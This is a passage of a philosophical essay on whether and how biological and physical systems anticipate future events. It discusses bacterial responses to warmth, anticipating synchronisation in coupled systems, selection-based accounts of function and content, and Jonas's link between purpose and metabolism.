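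The schema improves on a direct link between warmth and behaviour because it includes a state between them. If warmth acted directly on the genes for aerobic respiration, a cell would prepare just as well, but nothing inside it would have any special connection with low oxygen. In Sims's cell, warmth brings on M2, a state that low oxygen also brings on, so there is some reason to call M2 the cell's low-oxygen state.

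Biologists could test for such a state by interfering with it. If they blocked the step from M1 to M2, the cell should stop preparing for low oxygen but still react to it. If they switched on M2 without any warming, the cell should prepare anyway. The model view needs this kind of internal evidence because an observer can read beliefs into any successful regulator.

However, it isn't quite enough that a cue brings on the same state as the event it precedes. A wooden door that swells in the damp air before rain would also swell in the rain, but the door doesn't use its swelling. Even if the swollen door keeps the hall drier, only the householder benefits. Anyone who wants to say that the cell anticipates and the door doesn't has to explain what it is for a system to use one of its own states, and neither correspondence nor a head start explains that.

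### Four kinds of anticipation, one of them without predictions

Researchers who build artificial agents need to know what a prediction does once the agent has it. Martin Butz, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre Gérard sorted anticipatory behaviour along these lines in 2003:

- In *implicit* anticipation, the system predicts nothing. It goes straight from its input and internal state to an action, and the action suits what comes next because evolution or a designer arranged it that way.
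- In *payoff* anticipation, the system predicts how good the result of each action will be and chooses accordingly. A rat may press the better of two levers in this way without any prediction of what will drop into the tray.
- In *sensory* anticipation, predictions affect what the system perceives. A listener who expects a certain note may pick it out of a noisy recording.
- In *state* anticipation, the system predicts future states of the world and lets them influence its choice of action, as a driver does when she avoids a road because she foresees a traffic jam.

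The word "implicit" doesn't quite fit here. Butz and his colleagues define anticipatory behaviour in general as behaviour that depends on predictions, expectations or beliefs about the future as well as on the past and present. Implicit anticipation doesn't meet that definition, because it involves no prediction. An implicit promise is still a promise, although nobody has put it into words, but a system with implicit anticipation doesn't have even an unstated prediction. A biologist who knows the habitat can supply one, which makes this a case of what the first section called metaphorical anticipation.

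Sims's cell is hard to place in this scheme. M2 precedes the event and guides what the cell does, which seems like a very limited form of state anticipation. Yet the cell doesn't compare possible actions, and most people would call its behaviour implicit. The disagreement is partly about how much a state has to do to count as a prediction.

The Austrian constructivist Alexander Riegler thinks that the implicit kind underlies all the others. In *Whose Anticipations?* (2003), he objects that Rosen's definition tacitly assumes a conscious builder of models. He relies on Benjamin Libet's experiments on voluntary movement, in which subjects reported deciding to move about 200 milliseconds before they moved, but a characteristic electrical signal in the brain began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Riegler acknowledges that critics dispute Libet's conclusions, but he takes the results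 to show that processes outside consciousness produce our anticipations.

Riegler may be right about consciousness, but this doesn't show that anticipation can happen without a model. Rosen's definition doesn't mention awareness, and a cell could meet it. One of Riegler's own examples supports Rosen's view. Expert tennis players read the opponent's posture and anticipate where the ball will go before the opponent hits it. Riegler suggests that the same expert would look inept against a Martian with a different body. We should expect this if the expert relies, without knowing it, on a model of how human bodies move.

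### Whether memory is the model

If organisms contain models, we should be able to find them. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *Anticipation, memory, and top-down causation in living systems*, proposes that in biology "the model is the memory". She uses "memory" to mean any physical trace of past conditions, such as a chemical mark on a gene, a change in the connections between nerve cells or a stretch of DNA. These traces shape what the organism does next, and because conditions tend to recur, they prepare it for future conditions.

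One of her examples is bacteria that have survived a virus. They can store a piece of the virus's DNA in a region of their own genome known as CRISPR, and use it to recognise and destroy the same virus later. The anticipatory step is storing the DNA. The first infection is the cue, the storage is the response and the second infection is the later event. Destroying the virus when it returns is not anticipatory, because the cell is reacting to a virus that has already arrived.

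Almost everything keeps traces of its past, so a lasting trace is not enough by itself for anticipation. Dodig-Crnkovic notes that a dent in a metal plate records an impact and the folds of a mountain record old pressures. She argues that these records are passive, whereas living systems use their traces to adjust their behaviour to expected conditions.

The distinction is hard to maintain. A flood cuts a channel, and the next flood runs down it. The channel is a trace of past water that guides later water, but few people would say that the river has prepared for the flood. A callus seems different because it benefits the body. Rubbing thickens the skin, and thick skin protects against more rubbing. But then the callus differs from the channel because of this benefit, which is not part of the concept of memory. Dodig-Crnkovic herself makes a partial concession here by attributing a "primitive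 anticipatory capacity" to certain nonliving, self-sustaining networks of chemical reactions.

Unlike a memory, a model can also be about something that has never happened before. A stored piece of viral DNA prepares the cell for that virus or a close relative. The engineers who planned the first Moon landing had no memory of an earlier one, but they could combine memories of many other things into a model of something new. Dodig-Crnkovic allows for this in animals with nervous systems, which can simulate the results of different actions. It seems better, then, to think of memory as the material for a model, though the simplest organisms may have only the memory.

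### Anticipation without a model

The main objection to Rosen is that some systems get ahead of events without any model. The Belgian systems theorist Daniel Dubois distinguished two cases. In *weak anticipation*, a system relies on predictions from a model. In *strong anticipation*, the system's own dynamics, including its coupling to its surroundings, put it ahead. ("Strong" doesn't mean that the anticipation is more accurate or reaches further.)

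Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, explain the distinction with a baseball player catching a high ball. The player could in principle estimate the ball's speed and direction, calculate where and when it will land, and run there. This would be weak anticipation. But the player can also catch the ball without these calculations.

Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball travels horizontally at speed *v* and lands after a time *T*. At time *t* its height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is *v*(*T* − *t*). Someone standing at the landing point sees the ball at an angle α above the horizontal, where

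tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / [*v*(*T* − *t*)] = *gt* / 2*v*

So tan α grows at a constant rate. Its growth speeds up if the player is too far forward and slows down if she is too far back, so she can run back when the ball's image speeds up and forward when it slows down. If she keeps the rate steady, she will be where the ball lands without having worked out where that was.

This is an alternative to calculation, and it gives us a good reason not to assume that every well-timed action needs an internal simulation. The player's rule for running still relies on a lawful link between what she sees now and where the ball will land, but she doesn't need any internal state that corresponds to the landing place before she gets there.

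Riegler (2001), in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, reaches strong anticipation through animal behaviour. He traces anticipation to *canalisation*, meaning that a system's organisation forces its activity along certain paths, as a water slide forces a swimmer along its course. A snake strikes at prey by sight, finds the struck prey by smell and finds its head by touch. A boa holding prey in its coils may still search all around for it by smell, though its body must carry ample information about where the prey is. A greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to the nest with her bill, and if someone removes the egg halfway, she carries on until her bill reaches the nest.

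These cases are convincing, though limited. A goose that compared what was happening with a predicted egg should notice that the egg had gone. Riegler's example of the dog is harder for him. When a hare runs behind a bush, the dog uses the hare's last speed and direction to work out where it will reappear. Speed and direction can combine in endless ways, and a separate channel for each combination would be clumsy. Riegler points out that the dog will be wrong if the hare escapes through a tunnel, but a dog using a model that left out tunnels would make the same mistake.

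Riegler also argues that people don't behave as if they were consulting models. In a classic experiment, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jugs. Once they had found a method that worked, they kept using it on problems with a much simpler solution. Riegler thinks they would have found the simpler solution if they had a model to consult. But somebody with a good map may still drive to work by the usual road. The experiment shows that people don't always look for a better method, but they may still have the means to find one.

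His more general argument uses the *frame problem* from artificial intelligence. Even a simple action has countless logical implications, and an agent that tried to work through them all would never act. Sorting out which ones are relevant only adds to the work. This is a serious difficulty for a model made of explicit statements about everything, but it hardly applies to Sims's cell, whose model has one implication. Schomaker (2004), in *Anticipation in cybernetic systems*, similarly grants that simple mechanisms can produce complex behaviour but rejects what he calls "mindless anti-representationalism".

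### A follower that runs ahead of its driver

The best evidence for strong anticipation comes from physics. In 2000, the German physicist Henning Voss described *anticipating synchronisation*, in which one system drives another and the driven system runs ahead. The driver has a state *x* that depends partly on its own past:

d*x*/d*t* = −*a* *x*(*t*) + *f*(*x*(*t* − τ))

Here *a* is a positive constant, τ is a delay and *f* is any suitable function. The driver could be a laser that gets some of its own light back from a mirror. The follower has a state *y* and receives the driver's present state directly:

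d*y*/d*t* = −*a* *y*(*t*) + *f*(*x*(*t*))

Now compare the follower at time *t* with the driver at the later time *t* + τ. Putting *t* + τ in place of *t* in the driver's equation gives

d*x*(*t* + τ)/d*t* = −*a* *x*(*t* + τ) + *f*(*x*(*t*))

The last term is the same as in the follower's equation, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. Write *G*(*t*) = *y*(*t*) − *x*(*t* + τ) for the gap. Then

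d*G*/d*t* = −*a* *G*, and so *G*(*t*) = *G*(0) e^(−*at*)

The gap shrinks towards zero wherever the two systems start. With *a* = 1, it is below 1% of its starting size after 5 time units. From then on, the follower closely matches what the driver will do a time τ later. This holds even if the driver is chaotic, where small forecast errors would normally grow very quickly. Stepp and Turvey simulated such a pair with *f*(*x*) = −20 sin *x* and τ = 2, and they also reproduce measurements from two coupled lasers in which the receiving laser is ahead of the one driving it.

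The follower leads the driver without receiving any signal from the future. The driver's present state fixes the feedback it will receive a time τ later, once the signal has gone round the loop, while the follower gets the same signal immediately. If the signal took a time *c* to reach the follower, the same subtraction would give a lead of only τ − *c*, and the follower would lag behind once *c* exceeded τ. *Anticipated synchronization in coupled chaotic maps with delays* attributes the effect to an interplay of memory and relaxation. In these equations, the loop is the memory, and the term −*a* *y* is the relaxation, through which the follower loses the effects of its starting point.

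*Analytical Investigation of Anticipating Chaos Synchronization in Time-Delayed and Cascaded Systems* shows that chaining such systems can extend the anticipation time. If the follower drives a second follower in the same way, the second settles a time τ ahead of the first, and so 2τ ahead of the driver.

In another version, the delay is in the follower:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*(*t*))

d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*(*t*)) + *K* [*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − τ)]

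The bracketed term pushes the follower until its own past state matches the driver's present state. If the two match, the term is zero, so it stops correcting the follower, whose present state now matches the driver's future state. This version is closer to biology because signals in nerves and muscles take time. Stepp and Turvey point out that the delay produces the follower's lead here. Engineers and neuroscientists usually treat such delays as a nuisance that an internal model has to make up for.

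Success is less certain than in the laser equations, though. Ortiz del Campo, Galla and Toral (2026), in *Anticipated synchronization in systems with distributed delay*, coupled two identical damped oscillators that take about 6.3 time units per swing. Because real delays are seldom fixed, they gave the follower two delays, 0.2 time units apart. With an average delay of 0.8, the follower ran ahead of the driver by about an eighth of a swing. With an average of 1.1, both oscillators died down without synchronising, and with 1.4 the follower's swings grew without limit. For chaotic systems with spread-out delays, they found only approximate anticipation.

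These results weaken the common inference from early timing to a predictive model, because a follower with delayed feedback also comes in early. People who tap along with a regular beat tend to tap a few tens of milliseconds before it. *Body percussion and the biomechanical calibration of musical meter* treats this as the expression of a prediction and as evidence about a predictive model. The early tap may come from such a model, and there may be other evidence for one, but we can't tell from the timing alone.

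### Whether the follower is itself a model

*Delayed feedback embedded in perception-action coordination cycles results in anticipation behavior* argues that a major drawback of weak anticipation is that it can't explain lasers and electronic circuits, which anticipate but can't carry out inferences. However, Rosen's definition requires a model but not inference. In the laser equations, the follower has the same constant *a* and the same function *f* as the driver, and its states correspond to the driver's later states. The follower is therefore close to a working replica of the driver, which makes it a very good candidate for a predictive model.

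Stepp and Turvey argue against this reading that the coupling between the two systems produces the anticipation, and that the coupling term *K*[*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − τ)] is not a model of either system. The term by itself is not a model, but it acts on a system that already moves much as the driver does.

Their better argument is that the follower needn't be a replica of the driver. In one simulation, they used a chaotic system, the Rössler system, to drive a simple oscillator with quite different equations, and the oscillator still ran ahead. This does show that an exact copy is unnecessary. But the oscillator has the driver's basic rhythm built in and lacks only the irregularities. Left alone, it swings about once every 6.3 time units, and the Rössler system circles at nearly the same rate. When the driver turned abruptly, the oscillator made a large error, as a crude model would.

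Stepp and Turvey report that, in other simulations, anticipation becomes less reliable when the parameters of driver and follower differ. When they cut the connection between a driver and its follower, the follower kept up the driver's rhythm for a while. They use this to explain why plants and animals may keep a daily rhythm for some time in constant light or darkness, which others take as evidence of an internal model. But the rhythm lasts longer when the follower's parameters are close to the driver's. If the follower stays in step after losing contact because it resembles the driver, it seems natural to call it a model. Relaxation after a lost connection also explains the KaiC cycle poorly, since that cycle can keep going in a test tube.

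The receiving laser is ahead of the driver but does not use its lead. A chain of followers comes closer to meeting Rosen's definition, because the second follower takes in the first follower's state where it would otherwise need a later state of the driver. The first follower then serves as a predictive model for the second. If an engineer connected a follower to a switch that turns the driver down before it reaches a dangerous level, the whole device would satisfy Rosen's definition without a new kind of model.

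The contrast between weak and strong anticipation is therefore less sharp than it looks. The two may differ only in whether the model is a separate part that can run by itself. But Stepp and Turvey also hold that weak anticipation belongs to the system with the model, and strong anticipation to the larger system made up of both partners. On this view, the player and ball together anticipate the ball's landing, rather than the player alone. That may be a good way to study catching, but it doesn't support the idea that the player, or any organism, is directed at the future in its own right.

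Stepp (2012), in *Emergence of Anticipation at Multiple Time Scales*, argues that a general principle probably underlies anticipatory behaviour, since members of all five kingdoms of life show some of it. He proposes anticipating synchronisation as a candidate. But organisms can share an ability without sharing a mechanism, as birds, fish and horses do in moving about. Anticipating synchronisation also seems much better suited to rhythms and other continuous signals than to single events that follow a cue unlike the event itself.

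### What the follower cannot foresee

Suppose an outside disturbance hits the driver and makes *x* jump by an amount *P*. Nothing in the driver's earlier state indicated that this would happen, so the follower does not anticipate the jump. The gap between the follower and the driver's later state becomes −*P* and then shrinks at the usual rate. The changed state also travels around the driver's feedback loop and affects the driver again after a time τ. The follower receives the changed state immediately, so it does anticipate this second effect. It can anticipate only the effects of what is already in the loop.

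A system with a separate model can't foresee a disturbance that has no earlier sign either, so this limit, sometimes held against strong anticipation, applies to both kinds of system. They differ in which signs they can use. A model can link a sign to a different kind of event, such as a falling barometer to a coming storm, while the receiving laser can only continue the signal it receives. *E. coli* uses a rise in temperature to prepare for a fall in oxygen, which is not a continuation of the temperature change. Voss's equations therefore don't explain the bacterium's response, while Sims's schema at least has the right form.

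The schema still leaves the earlier difficulty about content. If M2 predicts whatever usually follows it, then what it predicts depends on which surroundings we count as usual. Biologists choose the gut without hesitation, and probably rightly, but nothing in the cell's present organisation gives them a reason to. The obvious reason is that the cell's ancestors lived there.

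## The view that a history of selection makes a response about the future

Perhaps the response of *E. coli* is about low oxygen because similar responses helped the cell's ancestors when they entered a gut. Biologists can discover such a history, but that history doesn't depend on how they describe the cell.

### Adaptive and teleological explanations

Suppose someone asks why the warmed cells turned down their genes for respiring with oxygen, and a biologist answers, "To be ready for low oxygen." She may be giving an *adaptive explanation*, which explains a trait by the benefits it gave to ancestors that had it, or a *teleological explanation*, which explains a response by the outcome it is directed at. Since the same words can express both, it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

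An adaptive explanation appeals to past benefits. As Vidunas remarks in a short review of a paper on teleology, the functions of organisms follow the statistics of a population's past, not the future benefits of an individual. A teleological explanation appeals instead to a present aim, as when we explain the jogger's run by her wish to be healthy.

A history of selection also explains different things than an aim does. Past benefits explain why the response is common among *E. coli*, but warmth and the cell's wiring seem to explain completely why one particular cell responded this morning. The jogger's aim explains why she went out this morning and doesn't explain how common jogging is.

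They also lead us to expect different things when the cue stops predicting the event. If the jogger finds out that running is ruining her health, she has a reason to stop and may well do so within weeks. If the cell's response is only an adaptation, each cell that inherits it should go on responding, because nothing that happens now can change what benefited its ancestors. Only the proportion of cells with the response should fall.

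A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Let *c* be the cost of responding, *b* the benefit if the event follows, and *p* the chance that the event follows the cue. The cell pays the cost every time but gets the benefit only sometimes, so selection favours the response when

*p*·*b* > *c*

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the response is beneficial on average whenever *p* is above 0.2. If *p* is 0.8, the average gain is 4 − 1 = 3. If the habitat then changes and *p* falls to 0.1, the average result is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so selection works against the response. But the individuals that inherited it still respond to the cue, and nine times out of ten they lose 1 and gain nothing.

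The population may take a long time to lose the response. Suppose *b* and *c* count offspring per hundred, so that responders now leave 99.5 offspring for every 100 that the others leave. If 99% of individuals respond at the start, it takes about 920 generations for their share to fall to half. If every individual responds at the start, the share can't fall until a mutation produces an individual that doesn't respond.

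Frozen Evolution's *Mullen is yellow in order to attract pollinators* applies similar reasoning to a real plant. If the pollinators that prefer yellow disappeared and others remained, the plant would most probably stop making its yellow pigment, but only "sooner or later". Selection would bring about the change over generations, and individual plants would keep flowering yellow in the meantime.

Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, warn that natural selection can't look forward because "it cannot incur costs in anticipation of later benefits". This doesn't rule out the bacterium's response, which is a disadvantage before the oxygen falls. The disadvantage and the benefit can both come before the cell divides, and selection depends on their total effect. But selection can't favour a trait that is harmful now just because it will be useful to distant descendants.

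Persistence isn't a perfect sign that an individual has no aim. People often carry on with something that has stopped working or never worked. Von Glasersfeld (1998), in *Anticipation in the Constructivist Theory of Cognition*, recalls an observation, which he tentatively attributes to the critic Cyril Connolly, that life insurers base their questionnaires on careful mortality statistics yet never ask applicants whether they pray. People still pray to survive, and they are aiming at survival whatever the statistics show. A better sign that an individual has no aim is that nothing it could learn would change its response.

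### Teleonomy and the debates it mixes

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word *teleonomy* in 1958. Some of his colleagues were so wary of purposes that they would say a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, when they plainly meant that it came ashore to lay them. Pittendrigh thought biologists could describe such behaviour as directed at an end without supposing that the end caused it. Teleonomy is this kind of goal-directedness, and it belongs to natural mechanisms such as those that evolved by selection. It requires neither purposes in nature nor causes in the future. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the word was meant to separate the goal-directedness of organisms from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan.

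The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the best-known account of how such a mechanism works. In his account, an evolved program guides a teleonomic process to an endpoint, where the process stops. A salmon's homing, for example, ends when the fish reaches the stream where it hatched. Mayr's programs were mainly instructions in DNA, though he allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify. The program exists before the fish sets out, so nothing in the future has to cause the journey. This also deals with the problem of the missing goal-object, because the fish still has the program even if the stream has dried up.

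Ernest Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. Nagel also objected that the knee reflex seems to be programmed, yet most people wouldn't say that it has a goal. This objection is harder to answer. Okasha himself thinks the program is at best a metaphor, because the activity of genes depends so heavily on circumstances.

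Okasha separates three debates in which biologists attribute goals. The first is about teleonomy, which covers everything from the growth of embryos to migration. The second, among researchers of animal behaviour, is about whether animals act on mental representations of what they want. The third is about evolutionary biologists' practice of treating an organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce.

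Worker honeybees, for example, eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. This is a colourful way of stating the behaviour's function if it is meant as an *ultimate* explanation, of why the behaviour evolved. Okasha thinks it is false as a *proximate* explanation, of what goes on inside the bee, because the bee doesn't really want anything. The statement that *E. coli* expects low oxygen can cause the same confusion. It may be a good summary of why the response evolved, but evidence for that evolutionary explanation isn't evidence that the cell has an expectation.

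Even within the debate about teleonomy, a behaviour's goal may differ from its function. The American philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they move so as to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright took the function of the movement to be a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. Powers's method of disturbing an input would identify light as what the plankton control, but anyone who thinks a history of selection makes a response about something has to say that the movement is about its function rather than the light.

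### "For the sake of" as a claim about the past

Wright's analysis turns "for the sake of" into a claim about consequences. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, attributes the same formula to the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. A system does *B* for the sake of *G* if

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The second condition mentions only a tendency, which earlier instances of *B* can have had, so *G* does not have to cause *B* from the future. Swallows that flew south in the past tended to survive the winter, and that is why swallows fly south now. A swallow flies south for the sake of escaping the cold even if a storm kills it on the way.

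Wright analysed functions in much the same way, taking a thing's function to be whatever it does that explains why it is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with decisively redirecting the debate and reads much of the later literature as refining Wright's idea.

According to *Functional explanation*, the condition that a thing is there because of what it does is "clearly too weak" to exclude mere effects. For example, a pebble might prop up a larger rock in a stream, and the rock's weight might stop the current from carrying the pebble away. The pebble is then there because it props up the rock, but propping up the rock isn't its function. Later selectionists exclude the pebble by requiring a history of reproduction, in which things with the effect left more descendants than similar things without it.

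Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, denies that intentional human action has the kind of history Wright describes. He seems to be right about the engineers who planned the first Moon landing, since no earlier landing could explain their work. He also argues that Wright's analysis doesn't remove the threat of reverse causation and doesn't cover impossible goals. An alchemist may heat lead to make gold, although heating lead has no tendency to produce it. The charge of reverse causation looks weaker if the tendency that explains a response belongs to earlier instances of that response. The other objections suggest that the analysis may work for inherited responses but that human purposes need a different account.

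Even for inherited responses, Wright's formula identifies only what a response is for. It doesn't yet show that the bacterium's response is about a coming fall in oxygen. The *G* in the formula has to be something the response helps to produce, such as growing well in a gut, and the bacterium's response doesn't tend to bring about low oxygen.

### How a selected state can be false

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan filled this gap in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and later papers. She looks at the mechanism that uses an internal state or signal, which she calls the *consumer* of that state or signal. Roughly, the state's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's activity to benefit its ancestors in the normal way.

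In one of her examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail when it notices danger. Other beavers hear the slap and take cover. Taking cover helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger. If a beaver slaps its tail after mistaking a floating log for a predator, the others hide unnecessarily and the signal is false.

Error of this kind is a problem for theories on which a state represents whatever it corresponds to. Bickhard points out in *Function, Anticipation, Representation* that a correspondence either exists or doesn't, while a theory has to allow for three cases: a correct representation, an incorrect one and none at all. Millikan can allow for all three because a history of selection determines the condition for a representation to be correct, and that condition may not be met on a given occasion.

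Her account applies to the bacterium as follows:

1. Warmth produces some internal state in the cell.
2. The machinery that controls the genes for respiration responds to that state.
3. This response helped the cell's ancestors because oxygen was soon low.
4. The content of the state is therefore, roughly, that oxygen will soon be low.
5. In the well-aired vessel oxygen stays high, so the state is false.

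The account gives us a reason to interpret the cell's response in terms of the gut rather than the vessel. It may also cover the acid-resistance genes, whose expression the same warming increases. The machinery behind them has its own history, in which its response presumably helped because acid followed. So a single internal state could mean low oxygen for one consumer and acid for another.

A state can also keep its content even if it is false most of the time. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, selection favours the response even if *p* is only 0.3, because *pb* is 1.5, which is greater than *c*. Seven in ten of the states would be false, but they would still be about low oxygen, since the response spread because of the three in ten that were true. If the content were whatever most often followed the state, it would be that oxygen will stay high.

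Many philosophers doubt that selection can determine content so neatly. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor describes the selectionist as reasoning that catching flies helped a frog's ancestors, so snapping has the function of catching flies, and so the frog's state of mind is about flies. Fodor calls this a reduction of intentionality to selection, and he thinks it fails. If all the small dark moving things where the frog's ancestors lived were flies, a frog that aimed at flies and a frog that aimed at small dark moving things would have caught the same prey and left the same number of descendants, so selection could not have favoured one over the other.

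Millikan can answer that the catch helped the frog's ancestors because it was food, not because it was small and dark. This answer works fairly well for the bacterium too. Warmth, arrival in a gut and low oxygen came together, but low oxygen explains why turning down aerobic respiration helped. The content is still somewhat vague. It could be that oxygen will be low, or only that aerobic respiration won't benefit the cell, and perhaps nothing in the cell's history makes it one rather than the other. But it is much less vague than it would be if we had only the behaviour to go on.

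Selection can also direct a response at an event that kills the animal making it. Okasha describes ants infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening, an infected ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps itself there, which makes a sheep more likely to eat it. The case has a cue, a response and a later event, and past benefits explain the response, but those benefits went to flukes. If this history makes the climb about the sheep, it does so for the fluke and not for the ant. A selectionist who claims that a system anticipates in its own right therefore has to add that the benefits went to that system's ancestors.

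### Viability and the role of experience

In *The Concepts of Adaptation and Viability in a Radical Constructivist Theory* (1981), von Glasersfeld argues that even the word "adaptation" is misleading, because it suggests that the organism is doing something and encourages people to think that the environment shapes organisms to fit. He prefers *viability*, which means only that an organism manages to survive. The environment eliminates organisms that run up against its constraints, but it doesn't determine how the others avoid them. He notes that hummingbirds, catfish, cockroaches and mushrooms all survive in Athens, Georgia, by entirely different means. If conditions change, some organisms that survive now may die out, while others may survive without changing.

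Von Glasersfeld adds that an advantageous trait must be in the genome before the conditions arise for which we call it adapted. He therefore reads Maturana's talk of prediction in living systems as an observer's description.

He distinguishes three kinds of anticipation, all of which rely on past experience:

- Some expectations are implicit in an action, as when we walk downstairs in the dark and prepare for the next step.
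- Other expectations are predictions of a specific event from the present situation, based on regularities that someone has noticed in the past.
- In the remaining kind, someone anticipates an event that she wants and tries to bring it about by producing its cause.

Von Glasersfeld grants that machines can simulate the first two kinds of anticipation, at least in theory. But he points out that the chess program Deep Blue doesn't know why it is playing or why winning would be desirable. A bacterium that has never been in a gut lacks even the implicit kind, because that requires some familiarity with what happened before.

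His argument for viability is a useful warning that an organism can survive without containing a picture of its surroundings. But describing the environment as something that only eliminates organisms leaves out competition. In the calculation with *p* = 0.8, individuals without the response needn't meet any constraint. They leave 100 offspring for every 103 that responders leave, so the response spreads over many generations. It spreads because a particular kind of event tends to follow the cue. Selection didn't produce the first mutation, but this tendency helps to explain why almost every cell has the response now, which is all that Millikan's account requires.

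The line between inheritance and experience isn't perfectly sharp either. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whom von Glasersfeld follows, thought of a reflex as having three parts: a perceived situation, an action and an expected result. He included the expectation because most infant reflexes disappear or change as the child matures. A baby turns its head and starts to suck when something touches its cheek, but this reflex fades soon after cups and spoons replace the nipple. That looks like an inherited response that an individual gives up once it stops bringing the usual result. (The reflex might fade at that age anyway, as the brain matures.)

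### The scarlet gilia

The American philosopher Fred Dretske accepted that selection gives internal states functions, and even meanings of a sort, but he denied that such a meaning explains what the organism does. His example was the scarlet gilia, a wildflower of western North America. Early in the season, its main pollinators are hummingbirds, which prefer red flowers. Later the hummingbirds migrate, and hawkmoths, which prefer paler flowers, take over. In midsummer, the plant changes from red flowers to white ones. It is natural to say it does this to attract the moths.

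In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguishes the *triggering cause* of a response, which sets it off, from its *structuring cause*, which explains why that trigger leads to that response. Pressing a switch turns on a light, and an electrician's earlier work explains why the switch has that effect. In the gilia, some internal change that comes with the season triggers the colour change, and selection explains why the plant is built to respond to that trigger in that way.

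Dretske doesn't think this is enough for the plant to act on what its internal state means. The internal change may indicate that moths will soon be the main pollinators, but that isn't why it turns this plant's flowers white. The plant's genes give the change this effect, and they would have done so even if every hawkmoth had died the year before.

A bird that learns to avoid a butterfly is different. It eats a monarch, which is poisonous, and vomits, and afterwards it leaves butterflies with the same markings alone. An internal state that indicates such a butterfly now makes the bird turn away, and it came to do so in this very bird because of what it indicates. If the butterfly had been harmless, the bird wouldn't have changed in this way. Dretske therefore draws the line in much the same place as von Glasersfeld, between what happened to a lineage and what an individual has learned. (Training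 an artificial network changes a single system, as learning changes the bird, though people often compare it to selection.)

Dretske's argument partly depends on a disputed claim about what selection explains. According to *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, selection changes how many members of a population have a trait but doesn't produce the traits of any individual. The philosopher Elliott Sober compared this to a classroom that admits only children who read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why any particular child can, since each child learned by being taught.

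*The Negative View of Natural Selection* argues that this position relies on a flawed test of what is relevant to an explanation, and that selection probably does help explain why an individual is well adapted. One reason to agree is that selection affects who is born, whereas the classroom rule has no effect on how children learn to read. Complicated traits also evolve in steps, and a later step is much more likely once selection has made the earlier ones common. But even if selection explains why this gilia has its wiring, Dretske can still say that the wiring will turn the flowers white whether or not the moths come.

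*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* defends the opposite view, that representations can help explain fixed responses too. It proposes a test: change the information that a sensory state carries while leaving its causal role alone. The well-aired vessel comes close to such a test, because warmth there no longer signalled a fall in oxygen but still set off the response, which was no longer useful. So the information affects whether the response succeeds but not whether this cell responds, and Dretske was asking about the latter. Both positions may be right, and which one matters for anticipation depends on whether a state's meaning has to explain the response or only its success.

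### A lion without ancestors

Bickhard makes the more radical objection that the past can affect the future only through the present state of things. Suppose that molecules in the air come together by chance to form a lion identical, molecule for molecule, to a lion in a zoo. On a selectionist account, the zoo lion's heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. The new lion's heart has no such history, so on this account it has no function, although it pumps just as well.

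The lions are in the same state, so they will behave the same way under the same conditions. Bickhard concludes that if only one of them has functions, then functions of this kind are epiphenomenal, meaning that they make no causal difference.

The same thought experiment works for the bacterium. If an ordinary *E. coli* cell and an instantly formed duplicate are both in the warm, well-aired vessel, they turn down the same genes at the same moment. On Millikan's account, the ordinary cell has a false state about oxygen, while the duplicate isn't mistaken about anything. In a gut, the response would have helped both equally.

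Bickhard reports that selectionists usually accept such results for the sake of an account of function that relies only on natural facts. They also have to accept the less fanciful result that the first organ to do something useful for its owner had no function, though similar organs in the owner's descendants may have acquired one within a few generations.

Selectionists can also reply that many ordinary properties depend on history. A hollow in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, though the wind might make one of the same shape. Footprints are still real, and detectives still have reason to look for them. Similarly, the heart's function is part of the explanation of why animals have hearts, and selectionists don't claim that it is an additional force that moves the blood.

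This reply seems good enough to defend functions as explanations of why traits exist, but it is less convincing for genuine anticipation. A footprint is interesting as evidence of the past, whereas an anticipating system is supposed to be directed at its future now. If one of two identical cells anticipates and the other doesn't, that difference has no effect on either cell. But if we give up history, we lose the standard by which the response in the vessel counted as a mistake. Bickhard looks for a replacement in whether an activity now helps to keep the system going.

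## The view that only a self-maintaining system can anticipate in its own right

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had already tied purpose to keeping oneself going in a 1953 critique of cybernetics, which he later included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He thought that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had confused serving a purpose with having one. Their target-seeking torpedo serves a purpose because its makers want to sink a ship, but hitting the ship does nothing for the torpedo. (If anything, a hit is worse for it than a miss, because it blows up.)

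Jonas located the difference in metabolism, the constant exchange of matter and energy through which an organism rebuilds itself. An organism must keep metabolizing to exist, so it has something to lose, whereas a torpedo can lie in storage for ten years and still be a torpedo. Bacterial spores are a partial exception because they can stop almost all activity for years and then revive, but no organism can do without metabolism permanently.

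If Jonas is right, a system's response could be directed at a later event for the system itself, because its continuation depends on what happens. No observer or line of ancestors would have to supply the direction. Maturana may have meant something similar when he attributed predictions to living systems. But a system can have a stake in the future without anticipating it, and Jonas's distinction doesn't explain how a system with such a stake comes to anticipate.

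### From a candle flame to a false indication

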